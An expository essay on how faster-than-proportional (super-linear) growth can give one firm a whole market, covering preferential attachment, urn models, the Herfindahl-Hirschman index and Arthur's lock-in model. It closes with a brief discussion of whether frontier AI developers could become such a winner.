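# Winner-takes-all markets from faster-than-proportional growth, and whether AI developers could become one

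## The question and the ideas it rests on

A winner-takes-all market is one in which a single firm is on course to win nearly all the customers. Many firms lead their markets for decades without doing so, which shows that a lead alone is not enough. In simplified mathematical models, one firm takes nearly the whole market exactly when a firm's chance of gaining the next customer rises more than in proportion to its size. Whether real technology markets work this way is disputed. The answer matters beyond business in artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and how many of those companies remain will help decide who controls the systems.

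### Preferential attachment

Preferential attachment is growth in which a newcomer is more likely to join whatever is already large. The newcomer can be a customer choosing a firm, an investor's dollar or, in the best-known example, a link on the World Wide Web. Barabási and Albert pointed out in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999) that a new web page is more likely to link to well-known pages that already have many links. Suppose three pages have 6, 3 and 1 incoming links, and a new fourth page links to one of them. If each page's chance of receiving that link is proportional to the links it already has, the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Whichever page receives the link then has a slightly better chance of receiving the next one.

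Strict proportion is only one possible rule. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks* (2001), Krapivsky and Redner studied a family of rules in which a page with k links gains the next link with probability proportional to k^γ. The attachment exponent, γ (gamma), sets how strongly a page's existing links affect its chance of gaining another. At γ = 0, they make no difference. At γ = 2, the three pages' chances are in the ratio 36 to 9 to 1, and the leading page's chance of gaining the next link rises from 60% under strict proportion (γ = 1) to 78%.

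The rule carries over to firms, with customers in place of links. If two firms have 55% and 45% of the customers, the leader's chance of gaining the next customer is 55^γ / (55^γ + 45^γ), which is 55% at γ = 1, about 56% at γ = 1.2 and about 60% at γ = 2. The table gives the leader's chance for larger leads.

| Leader's current share | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% | 60% |
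| 70% | 60% | 70% | 73% | 84% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 93% | 99% |

The leader's share tends to rise or fall depending on whether its chance of winning the next customer is above or below that share. When γ is below 1, the chance is lower than the share, so the leader's lead in market share tends to shrink, even though it still wins more customers than its rival. When γ equals 1, the chance equals the share, and the expected share stays the same. When γ is above 1, which is called super-linear attachment, the chance is higher than the share, so the lead tends to grow. In the 55% row at γ = 1.2, the leader's advantage is only one percentage point, but it applies to every new customer and grows to more than three points by the time the leader has 70% of the market.

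In the middle case, γ = 1, luck can leave two firms that start level with very different shares. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* describes an experiment that the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov considered in 1907. An urn holds one white ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The chance of drawing each colour always equals its current share, so γ = 1. After two draws the urn is equally likely to hold three white and one black, two of each, or one white and three black. After any number of draws, every possible split has the same probability. Two firms that start level under this rule may therefore end near 50/50 or near 90/10, depending on who happened to win the early customers. The rule does not steadily push either firm's share towards 100%.

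Krapivsky and Redner studied a network in which new pages keep arriving, which resembles a market with constant entry. They proved that for γ above 1, a single page ends up linked to almost every other, a result they called "winner take all". For γ below 1, pages with very many links are extremely rare. At exactly γ = 1, a few pages have very many links and most have few, a pattern called a power law. Even the largest page's links grow only with the square root of the number of pages, so its share of all links keeps falling as the network expands.

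Scientific citations are spread very unevenly, but no single paper dominates. In a set of 783,339 papers that Krapivsky and Redner examined, the most-cited paper had 8,904 of some 6.7 million citations, about one in 750. They found that this count fitted both γ of about 0.86 and a rule that is proportional for large k. The two are hard to tell apart because, as Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz warned in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000), the distributions for γ between roughly 0.8 and 1 look much alike over the range that data usually cover.

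Nobody in these models needs to know which firm or page is the largest. In *Local network growth*, Vazquez (2026) argues that preferential attachment is only the large-scale result of simple local behaviour. A newcomer who picks a page at random and then moves to one of its neighbours will land on well-connected pages more often than on obscure ones. Krapivsky and Redner described a similar case, in which authors copy references from the papers they cite.

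The market equivalent is a customer who asks one randomly chosen user which service they use and buys the same one. The chance of picking each firm then equals its share, so plain imitation produces γ = 1. For γ to exceed 1, a larger firm's advantage in winning customers must be more than proportional to its size. If the customer asks three users and follows the majority, a firm with 55% of the market wins the sale about 57% of the time, roughly as it would at γ = 1.5. A product that becomes more useful as more people use it could have a similar effect, though whether it does in a given market has to be tested with data.

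### Gibrat's law

Economists call the borderline case Gibrat's law. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2009) defines it as the claim that the distribution of a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size. The weaker version, which matters most here, requires only that small and large firms have the same average percentage growth. If that average is 5%, a firm with 1,000 customers can expect 50 more, and a firm with 100,000 can expect 5,000 more.

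This corresponds to γ = 1. A firm ten times as large as its rival gains ten times as many customers, so both grow at the same percentage rate. At γ = 1.2, the larger firm would gain almost sixteen times as many, and its percentage growth rate would be nearly 60% higher than the smaller firm's. At γ = 0.8, it would gain only about six times as many and would grow more slowly in percentage terms. Researchers can therefore use records of firms' growth to test for super-linear attachment, even without data on individual customers' choices.

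The law is named after Robert Gibrat, whose 1931 work on French industrial firms began the systematic study of firm sizes, according to the history in *Firm Sizes*. Later models kept its core idea. For example, *The Growth of Business Firms* (2007) assumes that an existing firm's chance of taking up a new business opportunity is proportional to its current size.

Firms with the same expected growth rate can still end up very different in size. Gabaix notes that if each firm's percentage growth is an independent random draw every year, firm sizes spread apart without limit unless there is some friction, such as a force that keeps small firms from shrinking away. Because accumulated luck can make a market very unequal even when size gives no advantage, a large leader is weak evidence that γ is above 1.

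### Where the idea comes from

The idea is about a century old, and researchers in several fields have discovered it independently. In 1925 the British statistician Udny Yule used it to explain why a few biological genera contain a great many species while most contain few. Any species can give rise to a new one, so a genus with more species gains new ones faster. Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, conjectured that the same probability mechanism lay behind Yule's genera and four other patterns, namely the frequency of words in prose, the number of papers scientists publish, the populations of cities and the distribution of incomes. In his model of a text, the chance that the next word repeats an earlier one is proportional to how often the writer has already used it. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), applied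 the scheme to scientific citations, describing it as success breeding success. Barabási and Albert applied it to the web in 1999 and gave it its present name, though Simkin and Roychowdhury describe their work as a rediscovery of Simon's model. Barabási and Albert assumed γ = 1, and mentioned that in simulations the power law appeared only at that value. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz solved the remaining cases in 2000, and Krapivsky and Redner followed with a longer treatment.

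Price distinguished his version of the process from Markov's urn. In his version, success raises the chance of further success, but failure doesn't lower it, so a paper that nobody cites this year is no less likely to be cited next year. In Markov's urn, each black ball drawn makes the next white one less likely. The difference matters because two firms competing for the same customers are like the urn. A customer who joins one improves that firm's odds and worsens the other's.

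Preferential attachment is only one of several mechanisms that can produce a power law, though *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that people often take a power law in a network as proof of it. Gabaix reviews several others, including the matching of the most talented managers with the largest firms. A skewed distribution of firm sizes is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism behind it, and the better test is to track how firms of different sizes grow.

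### Measuring concentration

A firm's market share is usually its share of all revenue in the market over a given period, as ProMarket (2024) explains. To sum up a whole market in one number, economists and regulators use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the percentage shares. For three firms with 50%, 30% and 20%:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. Ten equal firms give an HHI of 1,000, three equal firms give about 3,333, and a single seller gives the maximum of 10,000. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, classes markets with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These bands come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which still shape US merger review according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

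By that standard the three-firm market above is highly concentrated, but it may be far from having a single winner. The HHI measures market shares at one moment, not how they change. A market with shares of 50/30/20 may be on its way to 100/0/0, which would make it winner-takes-all, or it may stay at 50/30/20 for thirty years. A market with a large but stable lead, say 70/20/10 with an HHI of 5,400, is winner-takes-most. The leader may earn far more than anyone else, but customers still have an alternative and rivals still earn enough to keep competing.

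Complete victory can take two forms in the mathematical models. Dominance means that one firm's share tends to 100%, though rivals may still gain occasional customers. Monopoly means that, after some point, one firm gains every new customer. In everyday speech, a monopolist is a firm with no serious competitor, which is a looser idea than either.

### What could concentrate in AI

Three things could become concentrated in one AI developer. The most visible is customers and revenue, which market share and the HHI measure well if the count allows for multihoming, or using several competing services at once. Someone who pays for two chatbots is a customer of both companies, so user shares can add up to more than 100%, unlike revenue shares.

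Technical capability, meaning what a company's best models can do, has no fixed total for firms to divide. One company's improvement takes nothing away from another's models, and can even help rivals if they learn how it works. A lead in capability is therefore most naturally measured as a gap, such as the number of months a rival needs to catch up, and an HHI of capability would mean little.

Inputs are what developers need to build and run models. The most important are specialised chips, the electricity and buildings to run them, money, and skilled researchers. Chips and money, like customers, can be divided among companies, and a company that buys up scarce chips leaves fewer for its competitors.

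The three can reinforce one another. Revenue pays for chips, chips make it possible to train better models, and better models attract customers. But any of these steps can fail. A company may have the most users without the best model, or the best model without enough chips to serve everyone who wants it. Evidence that one of the three is becoming concentrated is not evidence about the other two. Capability and inputs may also matter more than subscriber numbers to the question of who controls advanced AI.

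The question mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable available. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind.

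Customers may be drawn to a firm by more than its size. In *First to Market is not Everything*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues analysed a version of preferential attachment with an exponent of 1, in which each newcomer also has a fitness, an intrinsic quality that multiplies the pull of its size. For some distributions of quality, arriving early still determines who becomes large. For others, a constant fraction of all links keeps moving to newer and better arrivals, so no early leader is sure to stay ahead. Views of technology markets also differ in how much weight they give to size, quality and cost.

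One position is that these markets end with a single winner, because each gain in size makes the next gain easier. A second is that innovation prevents any lasting winner, because a newcomer with a better product can overtake even a very large incumbent. The third is that a few large firms survive, because the cost of competing keeps most entrants out and none of the survivors can drive out the rest.

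## What the mathematics of faster-than-proportional growth proves

Two kinds of model show how faster-than-proportional growth produces a single winner. One is a network that gains a new member at every step, and the other is an urn model, in which a fixed set of firms competes for each new customer. In both, one competitor's share tends to 100% when γ is above 1. The models differ on when the rivals stop growing altogether, and neither implies that the winner will emerge soon.

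### A network that keeps growing

Krapivsky and Redner's network grows one page at a time. Each new page links to one earlier page, chosen by the k^γ rule. The count k includes the link that a page makes when it arrives, so a page that has received no links yet has k = 1 and can still be chosen. After t steps, the network has about t pages and t links. Each link has two ends, so there are about 2t link ends.

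Instead of following individual pages, Krapivsky and Redner tracked N_k, the average number of pages with exactly k links. This number rises when a page with k − 1 links gains one, and falls when a page with k links gains one. Their rate equation combines the two:

dN_k/dt = [(k − 1)^γ N_(k−1) − k^γ N_k] / M, plus 1 when k = 1.

M is the total pull of the network, the sum of k^γ over all its pages, and dividing by M turns each page's pull into a probability. The extra 1 is the newcomer, which arrives with a single link. The long-run outcome depends on how quickly M grows.

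When γ = 1, a page's pull equals its number of links, so M is 2t. The equation for one-link pages becomes dN_1/dt = 1 − N_1/2t, and its long-run solution is N_1 = 2t/3, so about two-thirds of pages have only the link they made on arrival. Putting this result into the equation for two-link pages shows that they make up one-sixth of all pages, and repeating the step gives 4/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)] as the fraction of pages with k links. For large k the fraction falls as 1/k³, which is the power law. About four pages in a million have exactly 100 links. However, the power of 3 depends on the pull of even the smallest pages. It would become 4 if one-link pages had three times their normal pull and nothing else changed.

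When γ is below 1, M still grows in proportion to t, but the fraction of pages with k links follows a stretched exponential, roughly e^(−c·k^(1−γ)) for some constant c. This eventually falls faster than any power of k. At γ = 0.5, the largest page's link count grows only as the square of the logarithm of t, so it only about quadruples when the network grows from a thousand pages to a million.

When γ is above 1, M grows as t^γ. It cannot grow faster, because no page has more than t links, so each link end adds at most t^(γ−1) to the total. If it grew more slowly, the equation would eventually predict more than one page that had received every link so far, which is impossible.

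Counting link ends shows why there is a single winner. There are at most t one-link pages, so their combined pull is at most t, out of a total of about t^γ. Their chance of attracting the next link shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so nearly every newcomer stays at one link. These pages account for about t of the 2t link ends. Pages with a few links are too rare to hold a noticeable fraction of the rest, so the remaining t ends must belong to a hub, a page with about t links. Two hubs could not share them for long, because the larger would attract more than its proportional share of new links.

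*Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth* (2012) gives the same reason in terms of the hub, whose pull makes up nearly all of M. In a network of a million pages with γ = 1.5, a hub with a million links has a pull of one billion, while a million one-link pages have a combined pull of one million, so a new page fails to link to the hub only about once in a thousand times. At γ = 1, the hub would have a pull of one million, the same as the other pages combined, so it would get only half of the new links and its share would fall.

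Krapivsky and Redner's derivation tracks averages and leaves some steps unproved. Sethuraman and Venkataramani (2017) made it rigorous in *On the growth of a superlinear preferential attachment scheme*. They proved that, with probability one, a single page eventually takes the lead for good, and that its number of links divided by the number of pages tends to 1. Which page becomes this hub is random. Every other page's number of links stays below some fixed limit, however large the network becomes.

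How much the other pages can still gain depends on γ. Krapivsky and Redner found thresholds at γ = 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on. Each time γ falls below one of these, the other pages can grow slightly larger.

| γ | Pages other than the hub |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | Only a finite number ever have more than one link |
| 3/2 to 2 | The number with two links grows as t^(2−γ); only a finite number have more |
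| 4/3 to 3/2 | The number with three links grows as t^(3−2γ); only a finite number have more |

These groups are small even when they keep growing. At γ = 1.6, the formula gives about 630 two-link pages in a network of a million pages. At γ = 1.2, only a finite number of pages ever have more than six links.

Above γ = 2, the first page may even win every link. If it has won the first N links, its pull is N^γ, and the N other pages have a pull of 1 each, so it wins the next link with probability N^γ/(N^γ + N), or 1/(1 + N^(1−γ)). The chance that it wins every link is the product of these probabilities for every N from 1 up. At γ = 2 the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product shrinks to zero. At γ = 3 the product settles at about 27%.

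Krapivsky and Redner use the phrase "winner take all" in two senses. They first apply it to every γ above 1, which corresponds to dominance. Later they apply it only to γ above 2, where all but a finite number of pages link to the hub. This second sense corresponds to monopoly.

### A market with a fixed set of firms

In this network, every newcomer is both a customer and a rival, because a page that links to the hub can itself attract the next link. Few markets work that way. A market with millions of customers may have five serious sellers, and subscribing to one of them does not make a customer a seller. An urn model with a fixed list of firms matches such a market more closely.

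*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes such a market, using the example of competition between petrol, hydrogen and battery cars. Each sale of a battery car makes a dense charging network more likely and brings in money for development, which makes battery cars more attractive to the next buyer. A firm or technology with k customers has an attractiveness F(k), and its chance of winning the next customer is its attractiveness divided by the total for all the firms or technologies. Under preferential attachment, F(k) = k^γ.

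The smaller number of rivals in an urn lowers the threshold for monopoly. In the network, a hub with N links has about N tiny rivals, so its chance of missing the next link is about N/N^γ. The sum of these chances over all future links is finite only if γ is above 2. In an urn with two firms, a leader with N customers may have a single rival stuck at one customer. Its chance of losing the next sale is then about 1/N^γ, and the sum is finite whenever γ is above 1. A steady supply of tiny entrants, one for every customer, therefore raises the threshold for monopoly from 1 to 2 but leaves the threshold for dominance at 1.

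The general rule covers any attractiveness function, not only powers. With probability one, some firm eventually wins every new customer if the infinite sum

1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite for at least one firm. If the sum is infinite for every firm, monopoly never happens. For F(k) = k², the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. For F(k) = k it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which passes 14 after a million terms and goes on growing without limit. Among powers of k, the sum is finite exactly when γ is above 1. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, traces the result to Khanin and Khanin, who found it in a model of how neurons grow.

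The proof uses an imaginary clock for each firm. Suppose a firm with k customers waits a random time for its next one, with an average wait of 1/F(k). The waits follow an exponential distribution, so the time a firm has already waited doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to wait. When several clocks run side by side, each firm's chance of gaining the next customer is proportional to its F(k). The order in which firms gain customers therefore has exactly the same probabilities as in the urn model, even though the clocks run independently.

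With γ = 2, a firm that starts with one customer waits on average 1 unit of time for its second, 1/4 of a unit for its third and 1/9 for its fourth. These waits shrink so fast that the firm takes on average less than 1.65 units to gain infinitely many customers, which mathematicians call an explosion. Two firms with independent clocks have no chance of exploding at the same moment. When the first explodes, its rival has only a finite number of customers. The rival's later gains on its own clock never occur in the market, because the sequence of customers has no place left for them, so the first firm to explode is the monopolist. The clock is a mathematical device and doesn't measure how many months the process would take.

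At γ = 1 the average total wait is infinite, so no firm explodes and they all keep gaining customers forever. The average total wait is also infinite in a narrow range just above proportional growth, for instance when F(k) is k times the logarithm of k. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that one firm then dominates without becoming a monopoly, in that its share tends to 100% while every rival keeps gaining customers. The same pattern repeats among the rivals, so one of them ends up with nearly all the customers the leader did not take.

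A market can have a permanent leader without super-linear attachment. Forbes (2023), summarising the known cases in *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process*, notes that the ranking of firms eventually stops changing whenever γ is above 1/2. If γ is between 1/2 and 1, the same firm stays in front from then on, but the market shares of equal rivals still converge. At 1/2 or below, the ranking never settles. A firm that nobody has overtaken for twenty years could therefore belong to a market with no tendency towards a single winner.

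### How much an early lead decides

When γ is above 1, every firm starts with some chance of becoming the monopolist. *Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn* (2024) states that this chance depends on each firm's starting number of customers and intrinsic quality, so even a firm with an inferior product may win. If two equal firms start with one customer each, each has a 50% chance of becoming the monopolist. At γ = 2, whichever of them makes the first sale has a 54% chance of making every later sale too.

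In a larger market the outcome is much easier to predict. Gottfried and Grosskinsky give a formula for two equal rivals that have N + d and N − d customers. As N grows, the leader's chance of becoming the monopolist approaches Φ(λ), where

λ = d × √(4γ − 2) / √N

and Φ(λ) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below λ. Suppose that there are 2,000 customers and the leader has 51.3% of them, or 1,026 against 974. N is half the total, 1,000, and d is 26. With γ = 2, λ is 26 × √6 / √1,000, or about 2.01, and Φ(2.01) is about 98%. A lead of 52 customers out of 2,000 all but settles the contest.

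The imaginary clocks explain why such a small lead is enough. From its current size, the leader's average time to explosion is about 1/1,026 of a unit, and the rival's is about 1/974. The average gap is therefore about 0.000052 units, with a standard deviation of about 0.000026. The variation is this small because each firm's remaining time is the sum of a very large number of short waits, whose random variations mostly cancel out. To win, the rival needs its luck relative to the leader's to be about two standard deviations better than average.

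Luck averages out more in larger markets, so the same percentage lead is more likely to decide the winner. The table applies the formula to a leader with 51%.

| Total customers | Leader's chance at γ = 1.2 | Leader's chance at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 94% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The exponent γ makes surprisingly little difference here. At 20,000 customers, a firm with a one-point lead over an even split is nearly certain to win eventually, even when size gives only a mild advantage. Oliveira proved a related result for two firms: if one has 52% of a large market and γ is above 1, its share will very probably never fall back to 51%.

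Such forecasts hold only if the rivals are equal in everything except size and γ stays above 1 throughout. They also can't be used to predict the winner when a market is very young. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) considers two firms with different exponents. When the eventual winner has a much higher exponent and its monopoly comes late, the loser typically gets most of the early customers, until the eventual winner suddenly starts to get them all.

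### How long the winner takes to emerge

The exponent matters far more for speed. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives an equation for the typical path of a large market. With each new customer, the leader's share changes on average by (p − s)/n, where s is its current share, p is its chance of winning that customer and n is the size of the market. Solving the equation for two equal rivals gives the factor by which the market must grow for the leader to reach a given share.

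| γ | Growth needed to go from 51% to 70% | Growth needed to go from 70% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.7 million times | 185 times |
| 1.5 | 500 times | 11 times |
| 2 | 24 times | 5 times |

At γ = 1.2, the leader with 51% of 20,000 customers is almost sure to win eventually, but the market would need 94 billion customers, more than ten times the number of people alive, for the leader's share to reach even 70%. Counting purchases or dollars instead of people would leave more room for growth, but the market could still be far too small to approach the theorem's limit. At γ = 2, the same firm would reach 70% with fewer than half a million customers in the market.

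Two firms that start small can also stay close for a long time by luck. Oliveira found that the chance that the eventual loser still holds some fixed share, say 40%, after n customers falls only as n^(1−γ). When the market grows tenfold, this chance drops by 90% at γ = 2, but by only 37% at γ = 1.2. The loser's final number of customers follows the same power law. For γ of 2 or less, very large losers are common enough that the average final number is infinite, even though each loser's own number is finite. In Oliveira's summary, a clear leader takes a long time to emerge but is then likely to stay in front.

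Forbes simulated 1,000 firms that each began with one customer, then added up to a billion more customers, with γ set to 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The monopolist stood out most clearly at 1.3, while the sizes of the other firms followed power laws. Someone looking at a real market early on could easily see only the power law and conclude that growth was proportional.

The same confusion arose over the structure of the internet. A model by Zhou and Mondragón closely reproduced the internet's power law, even though it used γ of about 1.15, which should lead to a few giant hubs and almost nothing else. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (Krapivsky and Krioukov, 2008) showed that the model had not grown large enough for the hubs to take over. At that exponent, if each newcomer makes one link, the share of members with exactly three links falls to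 about 1% only when the network has around 100 million members. If each newcomer makes two links, it takes 10^17 members. The internet had about 10,000 at the time, counting networks rather than individual computers.

A distribution of firm sizes that looks like γ = 1 therefore cannot rule out γ slightly above 1. A market with γ slightly above 1 may behave much as if γ were 1 for its whole existence. For a forecast over ten or twenty years, the difference between γ = 1.1 and γ = 2 can matter more than the difference between γ = 1 and γ = 1.1.

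### Where the models differ from real markets

The number of winners depends on how many firms each customer chooses. Krapivsky and Krioukov also studied networks in which every new page must link to several different pages. With two links each, the network ends up with two hubs, both connected to nearly every page, and with three links it has three. The market equivalent is multihoming, where customers use more than one service. If every customer signed up for exactly two services and chose them by the same super-linear rule, two firms would each serve almost the whole market and hold close to half of all subscriptions.

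Another assumption is that the leader's advantage persists at every size. The theorems concern how attractiveness grows when k is very large, and data from a market split 50/50 or 60/40 cannot show that. Franchini gives an example in which customers ask three earlier buyers what they chose, then follow the majority with probability p and otherwise do the opposite. With p = 90%, a small lead near an even split grows just as it would at γ = 1.2. But customers who go against the majority always give the smaller firm some sales, and the market settles at about 85% to 15%. Measurements taken only near the start would therefore suggest winner-takes-all, although the result is winner-takes-most.

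Customers may also arrive in large groups instead of one at a time. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, studied two firms in a market where any number of customers can arrive in the same period. Each customer chooses independently, based on the firms' sizes at the start of that period. Under mild conditions on the pattern of arrivals, dominance still follows whenever γ is above 1, however fast the market grows.

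In this model, only extraordinarily fast growth can prevent monopoly, and even doubling every month is not fast enough. Suppose γ is 2 and the weaker firm has one customer in a market of n. Each newcomer chooses it with a probability of about 1/n². If the market doubles every period, n newcomers arrive, and the expected number who choose the weaker firm is only about 1/n. This number shrinks so quickly as the market grows that the firm eventually stops gaining customers. For the firm to keep gaining them forever, the market would have to do something like square its size every period. A market that started with 10 customers would then exceed the world's population after four periods.

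Sidorova contrasts this with earlier work in which each period's customers all join the same firm as a block, and a firm's chance of winning the block equals its market share. If each block is a fixed fraction of the existing market, one firm dominates even at γ = 1. Such a block can shift market shares substantially however large the market has become, so luck never averages out as it does when customers choose independently. A market in which a few enormous contracts make up most sales could therefore end with one winner even if size gave only a proportional advantage.

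Finally, customers in these models never leave, so a firm that loses the contest keeps all the customers it already has, and its share falls only because the market grows. If a rival has 30% of the market when the leader starts to win every new customer, the rival still has 15% after the market has doubled. If the market stops growing at the outset, the rival keeps its 30% indefinitely.

Cancellations and switching could either strengthen or weaken the leader. If customers who leave choose again by the same super-linear rule, each switch is another choice that favours the leader, and its share can rise even after the market stops growing. But customers may also leave because a newer product is better or because an old one has lost its appeal with age. The leader can then shrink, which is impossible in a model where customers never leave.

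## The case that technology markets end with one winner

People who expect technology markets to end with one winner argue that customers seldom leave a leader, much as customers in the urn models never leave, and that each customer it gains makes the next easier to win. Patrick Barwise, an emeritus professor at London Business School, set out this view in *Why tech markets are winner-take-all* (2018). He argued that new technology markets are highly competitive, but that once one company clearly leads, rivals can hardly ever displace it. IBM dominated mainframe computers in the 1960s and still did when he wrote. Microsoft and Intel had kept their lead in PC software and processors since the 1980s, and Google, Amazon and Facebook still dominated search, online shopping and social networking. Barwise borrows a phrase from the analyst Ben Thompson to say that dominant technology companies can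 be "eclipsed but not displaced". This happens when a newer and bigger related market overshadows their own, as mobile and online services did to the PC.

Barwise lists nine causes, and not all of them affect γ. Economies of scale, network effects and learning from data can make a large firm more attractive to the next customer. Habit and switching costs, such as a music playlist that won't transfer to a rival service, help a firm keep its customers, which makes a real market more like an urn, but they do little to win new ones. Hard-driving founders and a base in Silicon Valley may make a firm strong at any size. His examples include mobile operating systems, where Apple and Google both survived.

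The argument for a single winner therefore depends on network effects, data and fixed costs. For each of them, γ is the percentage by which a firm's offer improves when it gains 1% more customers, multiplied by the percentage by which the rate of new customers rises when the offer improves by 1%. Suppose that doubling a messaging service's users makes it 50% more valuable to a newcomer. If newcomers then join at 1.5 times the rate, γ is about 0.6. If they join at 2.25 times the rate, because most people pick the best service even when the difference is modest, γ is about 1.2.

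### Network effects

A product has a network effect when each user gets more value from it as others join. *Path Dependence* credits the idea to papers by Katz and Shapiro in 1985 and 1994. It gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. The effect can also run between two groups. For example, a restaurant booking service is more useful to diners when it has more restaurants, and more useful to restaurants when it has more diners.

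Leaving a network is hard when its users would have to leave together. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives the example of the classified-advertising site Craigslist. It has no ratings or reviews and doesn't require an account, so a user would leave almost nothing behind by switching. But buyers and sellers who don't know one another have no way to agree on a new site, and Craigslist earned about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees. Network effects protect a video-call service such as Zoom less well, because people who know each other can easily agree to move.

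The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of how one firm comes to win such a market. Alfred Marshall had speculated in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, but he couldn't say which firm that would be. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) treated the good start as a matter of chance and calculated the odds. A journal published the work in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

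### Arthur's model of lock-in

Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once and never switches. For illustration, half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who naturally prefer B. Each technology improves with use, so its payoff to a new adopter is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the number of earlier adopters, n_A for A and n_B for B.

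| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 12 + 0.1 × n_A | 10 + 0.1 × n_B |
| Type S | 10 + 0.1 × n_A | 13 + 0.1 × n_B |

The first R-adopter compares 12 with 10 and picks A, and the first S-adopter picks B. While neither technology is far ahead, both types follow their own taste, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one.

S-adopters prefer B by 3 points, and each extra adopter adds 0.1 points to a technology's value, so they switch to A when it leads by 31 adopters. R-adopters prefer A by only 2 points, so they switch to B when it leads by 21. In general, adopters switch when the lead exceeds their natural preference divided by the gain per adopter.

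Like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses, A's lead is certain to reach its upper or lower limit eventually. When the lead reaches 31, both types choose A. The lead then grows with every adopter, so neither type has a reason to go back to B. This lock-in amounts to monopoly in the strict sense. With these numbers, A wins with probability 21/(21 + 31), or about 40%, and lock-in takes 21 × 31 = 651 adopters on average. If A won after 651 adopters, it would have 341 users to B's 310, a share of only 52%. By the time the market had grown tenfold, its share would be 95%.

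Someone who knows every payoff in the table still can't predict the winner, because it depends on the order in which people happen to arrive. The result also becomes harder to reverse as the market grows. Just after lock-in, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 points would bring S-adopters back to B. When the market is ten times larger, the subsidy would have to be more than 586 points.

The better technology doesn't always win, either. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 9 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next adopter, while B would have been worth 39 if everyone had chosen it instead. Arthur thought the QWERTY keyboard was a real example of this. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his typewriter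 from jamming, and typists had learned the layout long before that problem disappeared.

No single γ describes Arthur's market. Before lock-in, each technology gets half of the new adopters regardless of its size, so γ = 0. After lock-in, the leader gets all of them, as if γ were infinite. A researcher who measured growth over the first few hundred adoptions would find no advantage to being larger, even though the market was certain to end with one winner.

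Arthur's model leaves out prices because nobody in it owns A or B. Lucas (2023), in *Non-equilibrium phase transitions in competitive markets caused by network effects*, simulated thousands of buyers choosing among sellers who keep adjusting their prices. The goods are nearly identical, but each becomes more valuable as more people buy it, which is called a network effect. When this effect is weak, sellers have roughly equal shares and make almost no profit. Above a critical strength, buyers concentrate on one seller.

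Whether that seller lasts depends on how fast buyers react. If they react quickly, the leader raises its price too far, because it doesn't account for how much of its product's value comes from being popular. Buyers then leave for another seller, which makes the same mistake. If buyers react slowly, the leader has time to find a price they will accept and keeps the market permanently. By slowing buyers down, habit and switching costs can make a temporary winner permanent, so they may matter more than their effect on γ suggests.

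### Learning from users' data

Firms can also learn from the people who use their products. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models markets such as web search and digital maps, where data on users' behaviour makes the product cheaper to improve. In the model, two firms take turns investing in quality. They split the market evenly when their quality is equal, and the better firm's share rises with the quality gap. Part of the cost of an improvement is proportional to the share of customers the firm doesn't have. If the market is split 60/40, the leader pays two-thirds as much as its rival for that part.

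The leader therefore tends to improve more, which widens the gap, attracts customers and makes its next improvement even cheaper. Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that if the contest has no end date, from almost any starting gap, one firm eventually captures the whole market whenever it invests, while the other never captures it. Neither firm then has much reason to innovate, because the loser knows that the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader knows that the loser won't try. Even if a rival hired away the leader's engineers, the leader would still have its data.

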